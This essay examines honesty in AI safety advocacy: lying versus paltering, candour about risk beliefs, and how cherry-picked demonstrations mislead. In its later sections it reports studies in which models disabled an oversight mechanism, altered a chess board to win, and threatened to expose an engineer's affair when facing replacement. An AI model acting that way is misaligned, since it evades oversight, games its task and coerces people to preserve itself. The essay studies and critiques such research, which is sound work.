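# Honesty and the Choice of Priorities in AI Safety Advocacy

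## The question and its terms

AI safety advocacy is the effort to persuade governments, companies and the public that advanced artificial intelligence could do catastrophic harm, and to get them to act on it. Advocates have to decide both what to say and what to work on. Nearly all of them accept that they must not lie, but they disagree about whether honesty should also affect what they choose to work on.

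Suppose a safety team at an AI company has one year of work to allocate. The company has released a model whose safeguards fail when a user phrases a request in a certain way. The team knows how to fix this flaw and could spend the year doing so. Or it could leave the flaw unfixed and spend the year demonstrating it to journalists, lawmakers and the public, to make them see how unsafe such models are. The team could do either without saying anything false, because the flaw is real and the model is in use.

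Leaving the flaw open will seem underhand to many people. But fixing it can seem odd too. If the team believes that this model's successors may kill everyone, yet spends its year quietly patching the current model, an outsider would assume it has only the usual concerns of a team with an ordinary product.

This raises two questions. Does honesty forbid the team to choose the less useful course for the sake of its message? And does honesty require that choice of people who believe the danger is grave? A "no" to either question leaves the other open. Someone can think the demonstration is honest and still deny that honesty requires it. On that view, the team has to decide on other grounds, such as which plan prevents more harm or what it owes to the model's users. Answering "yes" to both questions is much harder, because a team that believed the danger was grave would then have no honest way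 to spend its year.

People do take both lines. In *The Spectre Haunting the AI Safety Community* (2026), Gabriel Alfour of the campaign group ControlAI complained that people who fear extinction keep finding alternatives to "honestly telling lay people and policy makers" about it. Most of the alternatives he named are jobs and projects, so he was treating the choice of work as a matter of honesty. In the comments, Oliver Habryka accused ControlAI itself of dishonesty. He guessed that it had campaigned earlier for rules against deepfakes mainly to slow AI down, and had done so in bad faith. Alfour denied that the campaign was misleading. Habryka was objecting to choosing a priority for its effect on something else, which is close to what troubles people about the unrepaired flaw.

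### Who the advocates are and what they warn of

AI safety advocates have no common profession or membership. Alfour's essay attacks most of them but is an adequate guide to where they work. Some work on safety at AI companies. Others are evaluators, who test models for dangerous abilities at private organisations or government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute. Policy workers at think tanks brief officials and help draft laws, and philanthropists fund much of this work. Campaigners such as ControlAI buy advertisements, send cold emails to politicians and brief those who reply. Others are writers, such as Nate Soares, whose *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025) urges all of these people to speak more bluntly.

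The same person may fill several of these roles in turn. Joe Carlsmith spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, a large funder, where he researched AI risk. In November 2025 he joined the AI company Anthropic to help design the document that sets out the character of its Claude models. His case is relevant because he explained publicly and at length what he thought people could and could not infer about his views from the move.

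These people fear that companies will build AI systems more capable than humans at nearly everything, that the systems will pursue ends nobody intended, and that people will be unable to stop them. At worst, humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future, which the literature calls disempowerment. In 2023 hundreds of prominent people signed a one-sentence statement, quoted in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They agree much less about how likely it is. In a survey that year, 1,321 AI researchers gave a median probability of 5% and a mean of 16.2% for extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares those figures with the answers of a self-selected audience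 at Harvard, whose mean before the event was 50.5%. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists 46% for the researcher Paul Christiano and 99.9% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. A commenter on Soares's essay recalled that the AI optimist Quintin Pope had put the figure at about 1%.

Some of this spread comes from people answering different questions. Many give no date by which the catastrophe would happen. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has said 10% to 25%, but as quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), his figure combines the chance that a model goes wrong by itself with the chance that people misuse it or fight over it. Language models disagree far less than people do. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports asking 241 of them the survey's question, and nine in ten answered between 3.5% and 15.8%.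 Their agreement is weak evidence about the risk, because models trained on much the same text would tend to agree whether or not the text was right.

The spread matters because the question of what honesty demands applies only to someone who believes the danger is grave. An engineer who puts the risk at 1% and spends the year on the repair is hiding nothing. In October 2023, Connor Leahy, of the AI company Conjecture, and Gabriel Alfour accused much of the AI safety community of concealing its belief that AI progress should stop. One reader asked whether the people at the funder and the companies in question believed this. If they did not, the reader pointed out, a norm of this kind would turn plain disagreement into an accusation of secret dishonesty. An accuser therefore has to show what the accused believes before treating their silence as dishonest.

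### Lying, deceiving, withholding and candour

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), James Edwin Mahon gives the traditional definition of a lie: a statement that the speaker believes to be false, made to another person with the intention that this person believe it. A member of the team who tells a reporter "we have no idea how to fix this", believing it to be false but wanting the reporter to believe it, has lied even if the reporter sees through it. Because the definition depends on what the speaker believes, an advocate who sincerely puts the chance of extinction at 50% has not lied, even if that estimate is wildly wrong. Someone who privately thinks the chance is 5% but says 50% to get attention has lied, even if 50% is the better estimate.

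Philosophers still disagree about how to define lying. Several whom Mahon discusses don't require an intention to deceive, so a guilty witness who denies what the whole court already knows would also be lying. *Joseph Ellin's Definition of Lying* quotes a similar definition, on which a lie is any statement the speaker believes to be false. The difference matters little for advocates, because they want people to believe what they say, and the definitions nearly always give the same result for such statements.

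To deceive is to cause a false belief on purpose, and one can do it without lying. Mahon repeats an example of Kant's, in which a man packs a bag as though for a holiday in order to catch a thief. True statements can do it as well. Suppose the team shows the flaw to a group of lawmakers, tells them truthfully that it has been open for a year, and means them to conclude that nobody knows how to close it. If they do conclude that, the team has deceived them with nothing but true sentences. A careful selection of evidence can have the same result. Deceiving also differs from lying in that it has to succeed: if one of the lawmakers guesses the truth, the team has only tried to deceive him. And if he gets the wrong idea because he misheard, the team has at most misled him. (Ellin does allow that deception can be inadvertent. Many philosophers do not, and the stricter use is the more helpful one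 here, because so much of the argument is about what advocates intend.)

Withholding is leaving a belief unsaid. An engineer who gives a conference talk about the repair without mentioning that she expects AI to end badly for humanity withholds that belief. If her listeners go home with no opinion about her fears, she has kept them in ignorance, which Mahon distinguishes from deceiving them. Not knowing the capital of Estonia is different from thinking that it is Riga. But she may be counting on her listeners to take her silence as a sign that she is not worried. Ellin expressly counts this kind of withholding as deception if the silence leads the other person to a false conclusion.

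Much of the quarrel is about this boundary. Leahy and Gabe wrote that hiding one's beliefs "in ways that predictably leads people to believe false things" is lying, whatever one's intentions. A commenter replied that hardly anyone uses the word like that, though he granted that such behaviour is misleading and said one could argue that it is dishonest. He was right about the word, since on the traditional definition a lie needs a statement. But correcting the word does not settle the accusation. There is still a difference between misleading people predictably and misleading them on purpose. An advocate may foresee that her silence will leave people with a false picture, not want that result, and stay silent for some other reason. On the traditional definition she is not deceiving them, because she is not trying to cause the false belief. Some philosophers use wider definitions that include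 false beliefs a person merely allows, and on those she at least comes closer to deceiving people.

Candour is telling people, without being asked, what one believes on a matter that concerns them. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), Carlsmith worried that taking the job would signal more approval of the company than he felt. So he wrote that the technology Anthropic and its competitors are building has a double-digit probability of destroying humanity's entire future, and that Anthropic itself might play an important part in bringing this about. He could have taken the job without saying any of this. He also said that he would not regard it as his duty to speak up every time the company did something he disagreed with. Candour, unlike lying, is a matter of degree, which is partly why people find it so much harder to agree on how much of it an advocate owes.

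### Two meanings of "less effective"

The phrase "the less useful course", used in the example to describe the demonstration, is ambiguous. The repair does direct good, because nobody can exploit the gap once the team has closed it. Showing the flaw to lawmakers does not close it. If "useful" means directly beneficial, the repair is more useful almost by definition, as most engineering would be compared with most campaigning.

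But the demonstration might lead to a law that makes every company repair flaws of this kind, or it might bore its audience or teach criminals a trick. Total benefit includes all such effects, good and bad, along with the direct ones. By that measure, the demonstration may well be the better use of the year. An advocate who picks it for that reason gives up nothing and is making a bet about what works. The choice is hard only if the demonstration is still worse after counting what its message achieves, and "less effective" is best kept for that case.

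Advocates often argue past each other on this point. Alfour dismissed rival projects because "they don't work", meaning that they do little about the race to build superintelligence, even if they achieve their own goals. He thinks the main obstacle is that most lawmakers have never heard of the danger. A critic in the comments replied that it was not yet clear which strategy is more effective. He added that a speech by Ben Lake, a member of parliament who had signed ControlAI's statement, dwelt on experiments by Apollo, an organisation that tests AI models. If that speech is typical, the testers whom Alfour considers a distraction are supplying his campaign with its material, and direct work cannot be neatly separated from warnings.

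Alfour then made a separate argument based on honesty. He said that many people find it dishonest for a policy worker who believes in extinction risk not to make that belief abundantly clear, and that a reader who gives honesty no moral weight in itself would probably not follow him. This argument is needed only if the claim about results fails, because an advocate already has enough reason to give a warning that does more good than the work it displaces.

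### The order of the decisions

An advocate in the team's position has six questions to settle. Taking them in order helps, because the answer to an early question can make a later one unnecessary.

1. Does the act deceive anyone? The team has to ask what its audience will believe about why the flaw is still open. If the demonstration makes its impression only because people assume that nobody could have repaired it, the plan is in trouble before anyone has counted a single benefit.
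2. What must the advocate volunteer? A plan can deceive nobody and still leave a great deal unsaid, including how likely the team thinks a catastrophe is. The 2023 dispute over whether advocates should call openly for a pause in AI development was mostly about this.
3. Must the work itself express the alarm? Carlsmith stated his fears and then took the job he thought might do the most good. Someone who thinks that words are not enough will say that the job has to carry the message too.
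4. Is the warning really less effective, in the sense of total benefit? This is a factual matter, and a rough estimate with numbers can change the answer. If the warning comes out ahead, the advocate does not have to trade results for a message at all.
5. May a harm stay in place for the warning's sake? Most advocates who choose a campaign over a repair merely leave a problem to someone else. The team in the example would be keeping the flaw open because it needs an exhibit, while the model's users carry the risk.
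6. What does the advocate's role require? The company pays its engineers to repair flaws, and its users rely on them to do it. A campaigner whose donors gave money for a public campaign has made no such promise, and may be free to do things that the engineer is not.

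## Testing whether a statement or an act deceives

The safety team with a year to spend first has to settle whether its plan would deceive anyone. It can check the plan for lies quickly, because lying is narrowly defined. Mahon, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, splits the traditional definition into four conditions, including that the speaker makes a statement and believes it is false. If any condition is missing, the speaker has not lied, but may still have deceived someone and done just as much damage.

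### What the definition of lying leaves out

Making a statement means using signs with conventional meanings, such as words, Morse code or a nod. A man who wears a wig or fakes a limp makes no statement, so he can't be lying. Silence isn't a lie either, unless it has an agreed meaning. Mahon gives the example of Eric Luis Meza, a prospective juror in California who kept quiet and did not raise his hand in response to questions. Californian law treated this as answering "no", and the court found him guilty of perjury. Some writers don't require a statement and count any behaviour meant to give people false information as lying, but then "lie" and "deceive" mean the same thing.

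To lie, a speaker must also believe the statement is false. Using a true statement to mislead is called paltering. For example, John asks his girlfriend Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week, and she replies that Valentino has had mononucleosis for the past two weeks. Her reply is true, but she is using it to hide that she went on a date with him the night before. The safety team would also be paltering if it told lawmakers how long the flaw had been open so that they would think nobody could close it.

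Advocates may be more tempted by claims they haven't checked. Suppose an advocate has seen a recording of a model threatening someone, and tells a parliamentary committee that these models threaten people when cornered, without knowing whether this happens constantly or happened once. She doesn't believe her statement is false, so she has not lied on the traditional definition. The philosopher Seana Shiffrin is stricter. As Mahon reports, she holds that people lie when they assert, without qualification, something they are agnostic about. Thomas Carson takes a similar view of deception. If Michael has no opinion about whether a bridge is safe but convinces Gertrude that it is, and it turns out to be dangerous, he has deceived her on Carson's account. Mahon is not fully persuaded by this. Still, it would be odd for an advocate to defend her statement by saying that she had deliberately avoided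 checking it.

Jennifer Saul adds the condition that a speaker lies only if she believes she is in a setting where speakers vouch for the truth of what they say. Her difficult case is a totalitarian state where everyone recites praise of the government and nobody believes it. People testifying to a committee plainly vouch for what they say. People chanting at a march may not, so campaigners may have a little more latitude there under her definition.

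The encyclopedia entry deals only with definitions, but some of them contain an argument that lying to people is worse than misleading them. Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan thought that lying, unlike other deception, is essentially a breach of faith. Charles Fried described a lie as a promise that the speaker makes and breaks at the same moment. On this view, Mary only supplied true evidence, and John drew his own conclusion from it.

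That is too kind to Mary. John trusted her to answer the question he had asked, and she used that trust. Paul Faulkner allows that an implication can be so clear that the speaker has in effect told it to the hearer. The clearer the implication, the smaller the moral difference between a palter and a lie. Someone watching a demonstration of an AI system is in much the same position as John. They can't run the tests themselves, so they rely on the advocate to have picked a fair example as much as to describe it correctly.

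### Kant's luggage and the choice of a project

In Kant's example of the packed bag, a man packs where people can see him, without saying anything, and they conclude that he is leaving, as he intended. Kant did not count this as a lie, because the man has declared nothing and the onlookers have no right to treat his packing as an announcement of his plans.

The packing suggests a trip because people who pack are usually about to travel. It is a natural sign, as smoke is of fire. A person's choice of work is also a natural sign, since people mostly work on what they think is important. So when an engineer spends a year on routine repairs, it suggests to an outsider that she isn't expecting a catastrophe.

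But the engineer has not asserted this. No convention makes a year of repair work mean "I think the danger is modest", so she cannot lie by choosing a project. That changes if somebody has set up such a convention. Suppose an organisation announces that it always assigns its staff to whatever it considers the most serious danger. Its next project then comes close to being a statement, like the juror's silence, and readers of the announcement may fairly feel cheated if the organisation picked the project because a donor liked it.

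An act that asserts nothing can still deceive, as the luggage did. Whether it does depends on why the person does it. The man packs to make people believe something false, whereas the engineer repairs the flaw because criminals could use it. If an outsider concludes that she is relaxed about the future, that belief is a by-product of her work, which she would do even if nobody were watching. Wider definitions of deception also cover false beliefs that a person merely allows. Under those definitions, she may be deceiving every acquaintance who misreads her job, but the objection is then to what she left unsaid and has little to do with her choice of work.

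The demonstration is more like the luggage, because the team would choose it for its effect on what people believe. That alone does not make it dishonest. A teacher who drops a feather and a coin in a vacuum also does so purely for the effect on an audience. The luggage deceives because the belief it produces is false. If the model is in fact unsafe, a demonstration that convinces lawmakers of this informs them.

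### Three checks on an act

A team can therefore test any plan, whether it consists of words, silence or a choice of project, by asking three things:

1. What will the audience infer?
2. Is that inference false?
3. Would the effect survive if the audience knew the motive?

What people conclude from a startling recording of an AI system depends on who they are. A researcher will suspect that somebody made many attempts to get it, but a lawmaker may well assume that the system usually behaves this way. The team can test this by showing the recording to a few members of its intended audience and asking what they think it means.

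Checking whether the inference is false means comparing it with what the team believes, including about its own part in events. In the example, lawmakers may infer that the model is unsafe, which is true, and that nobody knows how to repair it, which is false. Even if they already held the second belief, the team has no excuse for relying on it, because most accounts of deception include deliberately acting to keep someone in a false belief they would otherwise have lost.

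As a last check, the team should imagine opening the meeting by saying "we could have repaired this in the spring, and we left it open to show you". If the lawmakers would be just as worried about the model, their worry did not depend on a concealed motive. If they would stop worrying about the model and start asking questions about the team, their worry probably did depend on one.

The check can give the wrong answer. A politician who dislikes campaigners might dismiss an accurate demonstration once he learns that a campaign group paid for it. Disclosure would then ruin the demonstration's effect without correcting any false belief about the model. So when a plan fails this check, someone still needs to consider whether disclosure would correct a mistake or only trigger a prejudice. The simplest remedy in either case is to disclose the motive and see how the audience responds.

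Habryka's complaint about ControlAI's deepfake campaign shows how the checks apply to a choice of priority. Suppose that, despite Alfour's denial, Habryka guessed right about the motive. A lawmaker who met the campaigners would have inferred that they thought deepfakes were harmful and the proposed rules were a good remedy. If they did think so, that inference was true. He might also have inferred that deepfakes were their main concern, which would have been false. Whether that mattered depends on the rules. If they were sensible rules for deepfakes, he could learn the campaigners' motive later and still be glad he voted for them. If the campaigners had drafted them more broadly than deepfakes required, to hamper AI development in general, they would have deceived him about what he was voting for.

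### A rule against lying, and what it misses

Some people in AI safety hold themselves to unusually strict rules about lying, and have argued about how much the rules achieve. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Meta-Honesty* (2018) starts from the rule that one should never say anything literally false. Yudkowsky, one of the first writers to warn of AI risk, took the rule from a fantasy novel and calls it the wizard's code. He likes it because it makes him easier to believe when he needs people to believe him, and because checking every sentence for literal truth teaches a person to notice the half-truths in their own thinking.

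He also thinks it can't be the whole of honesty, because he would lie to Nazis who asked whether he was hiding Jews in his attic. Refusing to confirm or deny would not help, because it protects a secret only if one also refuses when there is nothing to hide, and the Nazis would draw their own conclusions anyway. He therefore proposes a different rule, that people should be at least as honest as an unusually honest person and should answer with complete honesty when asked in what circumstances they would lie. Anybody who follows the rule has to be willing to defend each exception in public. He stresses that the rule does not permit people to lie freely so long as they admit it when asked.

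The rule could help a journalist who deals with advocates. She may be unable to find out how a particular demonstration came about, but she can ask, "Would you ever show me a failure without telling me how long you had to look for it?" An advocate who follows the rule must answer truthfully. If the answer is yes, he must also be ready to argue in public that an unusually honest person would do the same, and I doubt many advocates would want to do that.

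Zack Davis, in *Firming Up Not-Lying Around Its Edge-Cases Is Less Broadly Useful* (2019), replied that rules about lying address the smaller part of the problem. He could hardly remember when he had last told an unambiguous lie, because the need so seldom arises. "Literally true" can mean true as the audience will understand the sentence, which is hard to establish, or true on some reading, which nearly every sentence is.

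Davis takes his main example from Ayn Rand's novel *Atlas Shrugged*. A government science institute wants to discredit a new alloy that has passed every test. It issues a statement warning that after heavy use "a sudden fissure may appear", and that nobody can entirely discount an unknown molecular reaction. Davis imagines the young scientist who drafted the statement stopping after each sentence to check whether it is literally true, and finding that it is. The public comes away believing that the metal is dangerous.

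Statements about AI are easy to write in this style. "We cannot rule out that this model would hide its abilities under some conditions" is true of almost any capable model, even one nobody has reason to suspect. A company can also reassure people this way, by truthfully saying that it has seen no evidence of a danger it never looked for.

Davis compares a person who follows a firm rule against lying with a badly designed AI system. If the system's designers forbid one harmful method of reaching its goal, it takes the nearest method they forgot to forbid. A person with this rule and a strong motive to mislead will get good at selective reporting, and may feel very honest throughout. Davis admits that he has no better theory.

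Yudkowsky's own wording partly answers him, since one version of the rule requires honesty about when one would "lie or mislead". A questioner can therefore ask about selection too, but she has to know to do so, and most lawmakers at their first demonstration of an AI system won't know.

### How speakers and hearers judge a misleading truth

An experiment gives some support to Davis's fear that people who are unwilling to lie will palter instead. In *Artful Paltering* (2016), Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues asked 550 people to imagine selling a used car that had twice failed to start to a buyer who asks whether it has ever had problems. Everyone could tell the truth, for a 30% chance of a one-dollar bonus. Half could instead lie, for an 80% chance, and 55% of them did. The other half could instead say, truthfully, that the car had started without trouble in freezing weather the week before.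 This palter gave only a 60% chance of the bonus, but 71% chose it. Nobody was offered both the lie and the palter, so the experiment does not show anyone switching from one to the other. But a larger share of people were willing to mislead the buyer when they could do it with a true statement, even though the bonus was less likely.

Another experiment measured how paltering affects the person who hears it. Eighty students played the owners of a plot of land and negotiated face to face with buyers who were secretly working for the researchers. The land was worth far more to a commercial developer, and the students asked whether the buyer had commercial plans. All the buyers did, but only some said so. Others claimed to be planning homes, and others paltered by saying that they had only ever developed residential property before. The students then wrote down the lowest price they would accept.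 Afterwards they learned the truth and rated the buyer's honesty from 1 to 7.

| Buyer's answer | Students who believed the plans were commercial | Average lowest price | Honesty rating after the truth came out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 92% | $53.64 million | 5.99 |
| Palter | 8% | $46.46 million | 2.98 |
| Lie | 3% | $45.23 million | 2.32 |

The palter misled the students about as well as the lie did, and damaged the buyer's reputation nearly as much. The remaining differences between the two were not statistically significant, but with fewer than thirty students in each group, the study could easily have missed a modest difference.

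Speakers judge their own honesty more leniently than their listeners do. In an online negotiation between 98 pairs, buyers whom the researchers had told to palter rated their own honesty at 5.0 out of 7. The sellers, once they knew the facts, rated it at 2.8. Rogers and colleagues conclude that palterers fail to see how they look to others. The evidence for that is a little weaker than it looks, because buyers whom the researchers had told to be honest also rated themselves higher than the sellers did, at 6.1 compared with 4.6. Only about half of those buyers had told the truth. The gap was wider for the palterers, but the difference between the gaps did not reach the usual threshold for statistical significance.

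A palter looks worse when it answers a direct question. In a further experiment, 255 people imagined having paltered about a car's engine, and rated their own ethics at 2.74 if the buyer had asked about the engine and 3.41 if he had not. An advocate who is asked "how often does this happen?" and responds with another striking anecdote will probably get little sympathy later.

The survey of 184 executives about how often they palter deserves less weight than the rest of this research. Francesca Gino, one of the five authors, was later accused of falsifying data in other papers, which she has denied. In Many Co-Authors' *Living #49*, a page on which her co-authors state who collected the data, three of the four say this survey was the only study she helped with, and the fourth did not know. None of the figures above come from the survey.

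The experiments also concern people haggling for their own gain, whereas an advocate who misleads a lawmaker usually thinks she is helping him and everyone else. *The surprising costs of silence*, whose summary Yudkowsky quotes, covers seven experiments on well-meant deception with 3,883 people. Speakers often thought it more ethical to leave something out than to tell a kind lie, and hearers often thought the opposite. The speakers cared more about the guilt of breaking a rule, and the hearers about whether the deception helped or harmed them. So a hearer may judge a well-meant deception less harshly if he agrees that it helped him. An advocate can't count on a lawmaker to agree when he has put his credibility behind her evidence.

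### Selection in alarming demonstrations

Demonstrations of dangerous behaviour in AI systems are especially open to this kind of deception, because researchers can try many scenarios and show only one. Suppose that a model threatens its user in 1 percent of the scenarios that researchers might write. If they write *n* scenarios, and each has the same independent chance *p* of producing a threat, the probability of getting at least one is

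1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

With *p* = 0.01 and *n* = 200, this is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87 percent. The researchers will probably have at least one frightening case to show, and on average they will have two.

A model that made threats in half of all scenarios would also almost certainly have given them an example to show. So finding one hardly helps anyone tell a rare fault from a common one. The audience needs to know how many scenarios they tried. A viewer who starts out treating every rate from zero to one as equally likely, and assumes he has seen the only attempt, would estimate the rate at two thirds by the standard calculation. If he learns that there were 200 attempts and two threats, his estimate drops to about 1.5 percent.

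Showing the single case without the number of scenarios tried is a palter by the three checks. The viewer infers that the behaviour is common, the inference is false, and he would abandon it if he knew how the researchers found their example. If the researchers foresaw and wanted this, they have deceived him with a genuine recording. Adding the sentence "We tried 200 scenarios, and two of them produced this" would have prevented the false inference.

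The number of attempts is not always enough, because researchers often rewrite a scenario until it works. The attempts are then not independent, and the formula understates how likely the researchers were to succeed eventually. They should disclose the rewriting and explain how they chose the scenarios, since a 1 percent rate in scenarios designed to provoke threats doesn't mean a 1 percent rate in ordinary conversations. A company that reports no failures should also say how many scenarios it tested, because a model with a 1 percent failure rate has a 13 percent chance of getting through 200 scenarios without a failure.

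Disclosing how many attempts it took to find an example need not weaken a warning. If a company has claimed that its model never threatens anyone, one authentic threat proves the claim wrong, however long the search took. But an advocate can't honestly use one case to show that a behavior is possible and let the audience take it as evidence that the behavior is typical.

Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, find a lot of this confusion in research on "scheming", in which an AI system covertly and strategically pursues goals its makers did not intend. They work at the UK's AI Security Institute and say they want better evidence of the danger because they take it seriously. They distinguish what a system can do (its capability) from what it tends to do (its propensity). If a model disables its own monitoring when told to, that shows it has the capability,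 but not that it would do so without the instruction.

They draw a comparison with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. A chimpanzee named Washoe learned 132 signs and became famous for signing "water bird" when she first saw a swan. Researchers collected feats like this without asking how many combinations made no sense, or how often a good one would turn up by chance. Then Herb Terrace, a psychologist at Columbia University, documented every exchange between his chimpanzee Nim and its trainers. The recordings showed that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting Nim to make the right signs. Nim's longest "sentence" was sixteen signs begging for an orange. After Terrace published his results, funders withdrew from the field.

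Most of those researchers seem to have believed what they told the public, so on the traditional definition they deceived nobody, although they had first misled themselves. Any test that an advocate applies to her own conduct has the same weakness, because if she already believes the alarming conclusion, she will sincerely answer that the audience's inference is true. Terrace's remedy was to keep the whole record, including failures, and count the results.

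Summerfield and colleagues criticise the scheming studies for relying on anecdotes, lacking control conditions and using words that credit models with human motives. They think the methods are too loose to support strong claims either way. In one well-known experiment, researchers told a model to achieve its goal at all costs and said that "nothing else matters". When the model then read that its developers wanted something different, it sometimes disabled an oversight mechanism. A reader who hears only about the disabled mechanism will assume the model had no such instruction. In another experiment, models playing chess against a powerful program sometimes altered the board in their own favour, especially after being told that they could not win by normal play.

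Anthropic's 2025 study of what it called agentic misalignment raised the same difficulty for a much larger audience. Its researchers placed models in a fictional company, where a model could learn from company email that it was about to be replaced and that the employee responsible was having an affair. Some models threatened to reveal the affair. Someone who sees the headline "AI blackmails engineer" may think this happened to a real person, or that an office assistant is likely to do it next week. The first belief is false, and the experiment can't establish the second. A campaigner who repeats the blackmail story without mentioning that the company was fictional is paltering, even if the researchers described their set-up in full.

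Researchers who build such scenarios can fairly answer that they never meant to measure how often blackmail happens, just as a car maker's crash tests aren't meant to measure how often cars crash. A contrived scenario can reveal a dangerous capability before it appears in ordinary use, while there is still time to act. Summerfield and colleagues grant part of this, accepting that early release of preliminary findings can be useful and that there are good theoretical reasons to expect scheming. The disagreement is mostly over what such tests allow people to claim. One sound example and a description of the set-up are enough to show that a model can do something when given a motive and an opportunity. Showing that models tend to do it requires the number of attempts and a comparison, for instance with the same scenario minus the threat of replacement.

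The safety team's demonstration is easier to keep honest than these, at least about the model. The flaw appears on demand, so the team can let the lawmakers try the model with ordinary phrasings as well as the one that fails, and see how the failure comes about. But trying the model won't show them that the team knows how to repair the flaw.

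## How much of one's view must be volunteered

Suppose the safety team tells the lawmakers everything about the flaw, including that the team could have fixed it months ago, but doesn't mention that it expects a later model to kill everyone. Nobody asked, and the meeting was about safeguards. AI safety advocates quarrelled in October 2023 over whether candour requires volunteering such a view.

### The accusation

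In *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*, Leahy and Alfour (2023) described an argument they kept hearing from safety researchers, investors and others. According to this argument, it would be great if companies stopped trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system about as capable as a person in all areas), but they won't, so one should promote something feasible. Anyone who calls for a halt will sound extreme, and officials will ignore them on the feasible proposals too. One should therefore be tactical about what one says, while avoiding outright lies.

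Leahy and Alfour's main example was the responsible scaling policy, an AI company's published commitment to tie further development to safety measures. ARC Evals, an organisation that tests models for dangerous abilities, had promoted such policies as a "pragmatic middle ground" between a moratorium and doing nothing. Leahy and Alfour said that many people were praising these policies loudly while privately believing that a saner world would already have stopped. When the two argued for a halt, people told them that most of the AI safety community disagreed.

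Their argument has five premises:

1. Many people in AI safety believe that AGI development should stop, and that there is otherwise more than a 10% chance that everyone dies.
2. They don't say this in public, and they say other things more prominently.
3. Their audiences predictably conclude that they don't believe it.
4. Hiding a belief in a way that predictably misleads people is lying, whatever the intention.
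5. Nobody should lie in public about grave matters, even if it seems to improve humanity's chances.

They also called this "lying for personal gain", because the people who do it gain influence. Joe Collman, who agreed with most of the post, objected in the comments that someone who seeks influence in order to save the world is not acting for personal gain in the usual sense. He pointed out that the phrase would predictably mislead readers about these people's motives, so it failed the post's own test. Another commenter, Vaniver, defended the phrase, arguing that the influence would serve the speaker's own idea of what is good. But nearly everything people do on purpose serves their own idea of what is good, so that can't be what makes an act selfish.

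### When silence misleads

Keeping quiet is not a lie on the traditional definition, but it can certainly mislead, and it is worth asking when.

Daniel Filan, another commenter, takes iron supplements once a week. If he doesn't mention this in a short conversation, the other person will predictably assume that he doesn't take them. By Leahy and Alfour's definition he has lied, and to stop lying he would have to tell everyone many boring things about himself. Filan wondered what would give him a duty to announce that he wanted AI development to stop. He suggested that he might need to be a prominent voice on the subject, but the post didn't make this clear.

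Part of the answer lies in what the listener expects. Suppose a senator thinks that 40% of the people who advise him on AI privately want a halt. He meets one of them, and she never mentions it. If he assumes that nine in ten advisers who want a halt would tell him, and that nobody else would claim to want one, her silence should lower his estimate that she wants one to

(0.4 × 0.1) / (0.4 × 0.1 + 0.6) = 6.25%.

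But suppose that only one in ten of them would really tell him. Then the correct figure is 0.36 / 0.96, or 37.5%, and her silence is almost no evidence about her view. The senator's mistake is overestimating how forthcoming advisers are. The adviser could correct him without revealing her view by saying that she doesn't discuss her ideal policy in these meetings. This is close to Yudkowsky's rule of being honest about when one would be less than honest.

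*On Lies and Liars*, a follow-up by one of the two accusers, defines a lie as any communication that predictably makes people more wrong about the world or about what the speaker believes. Under this definition, people can lie by accident. It also allows for justified lies. For example, a famous person may lie about whether he is gay if he has to, because the public has no right to know. But the follow-up calls for extremely high standards when the subject is human extinction.

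A commenter asked who must be able to predict that a statement will mislead. If the listeners could predict it, they would discount the statement. If the speaker must predict it, nobody can lie by accident. The most workable reading is that a speaker is at fault when she knows both what she believes and what her listeners will assume, as the senator's adviser does. This reading excludes accidental lies, but that is a small loss. Another commenter had learned things through his work that he had promised not to reveal, and they influenced many of his other opinions. He asked whether he should state his real opinion, from which a clever listener might work out the secret, or the opinion he would have held without it.

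With exceptions for trivia, private life and other people's secrets, the duty to volunteer one's beliefs becomes a duty of candour, which is a duty to tell people one's beliefs on grave matters when they need them. This may well be a real duty, but it needs its own argument because the rule against lying doesn't establish it.

Leahy and Alfour argued that each person who keeps quiet makes it harder for the next person to speak, because the next person will then look like a crank. Junior staff copy their leaders, and outsiders judge what is respectable by watching both. On this view, people who keep quiet and complain that the range of respectable opinion confines them are helping to keep it narrow for everyone else. The argument persuaded some readers who disliked the accusation that came with it. In the dialogue *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy*, a participant called OliviaJ agreed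 that unstated beliefs make it harder for others to be honest, but thought that talk of lying and cowardice felt off. OliviaJ had once made much the same complaint as Leahy and Alfour, but after moving to Washington had grown more sympathetic to people who work with the government.

### Whether the accused held the belief

The first premise is a claim about what other people privately think, and several of those people answered it. Leahy and Alfour had singled out Paul Christiano, writing that his was "the loudest silence" and that companies were using his work on responsible scaling policies to make their race look safe. Christiano replied that he had never hidden his views. He often said that the risk would be lower if the world could coordinate to build AI later and more slowly. He usually added that this would be costly and politically difficult, and that he expected it to require clearer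 evidence of danger.

Ryan Greenblatt, who disclosed that he was friendly with many of the groups under attack, denied that the people cited held the belief attributed to them. He said many of them thought measures other than a pause could bring the risk below 10%. He also gave his own rough estimates of the chance of catastrophe, but warned that he had not considered them carefully.

| What happens | Greenblatt's estimate of the risk |
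|---|---|
| No particular policy assumed | 35% |
| The US president orders a pause in scaling up models in 2024 | 25% |
| A 2024 law creates a good regulator that requires something like responsible scaling policies | 5% |
| Countries jointly pause all AI-related progress, including hardware, for ten years or more | 3% |

Somebody with these numbers thinks the regulator is much better than the president's pause, so he isn't concealing a wish for the pause when he campaigns for the regulator. The figures reflect more than the effects of each policy since, as Greenblatt noted, a world that manages to agree on a long pause is probably doing other things right as well. They also help the accused less than they seem to, because the 5% belongs to a policy that a regulator enforces by law, while the companies were adopting voluntary policies. An advocate who relied on Greenblatt's reasoning while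 praising voluntary policies would need to make that difference clear.

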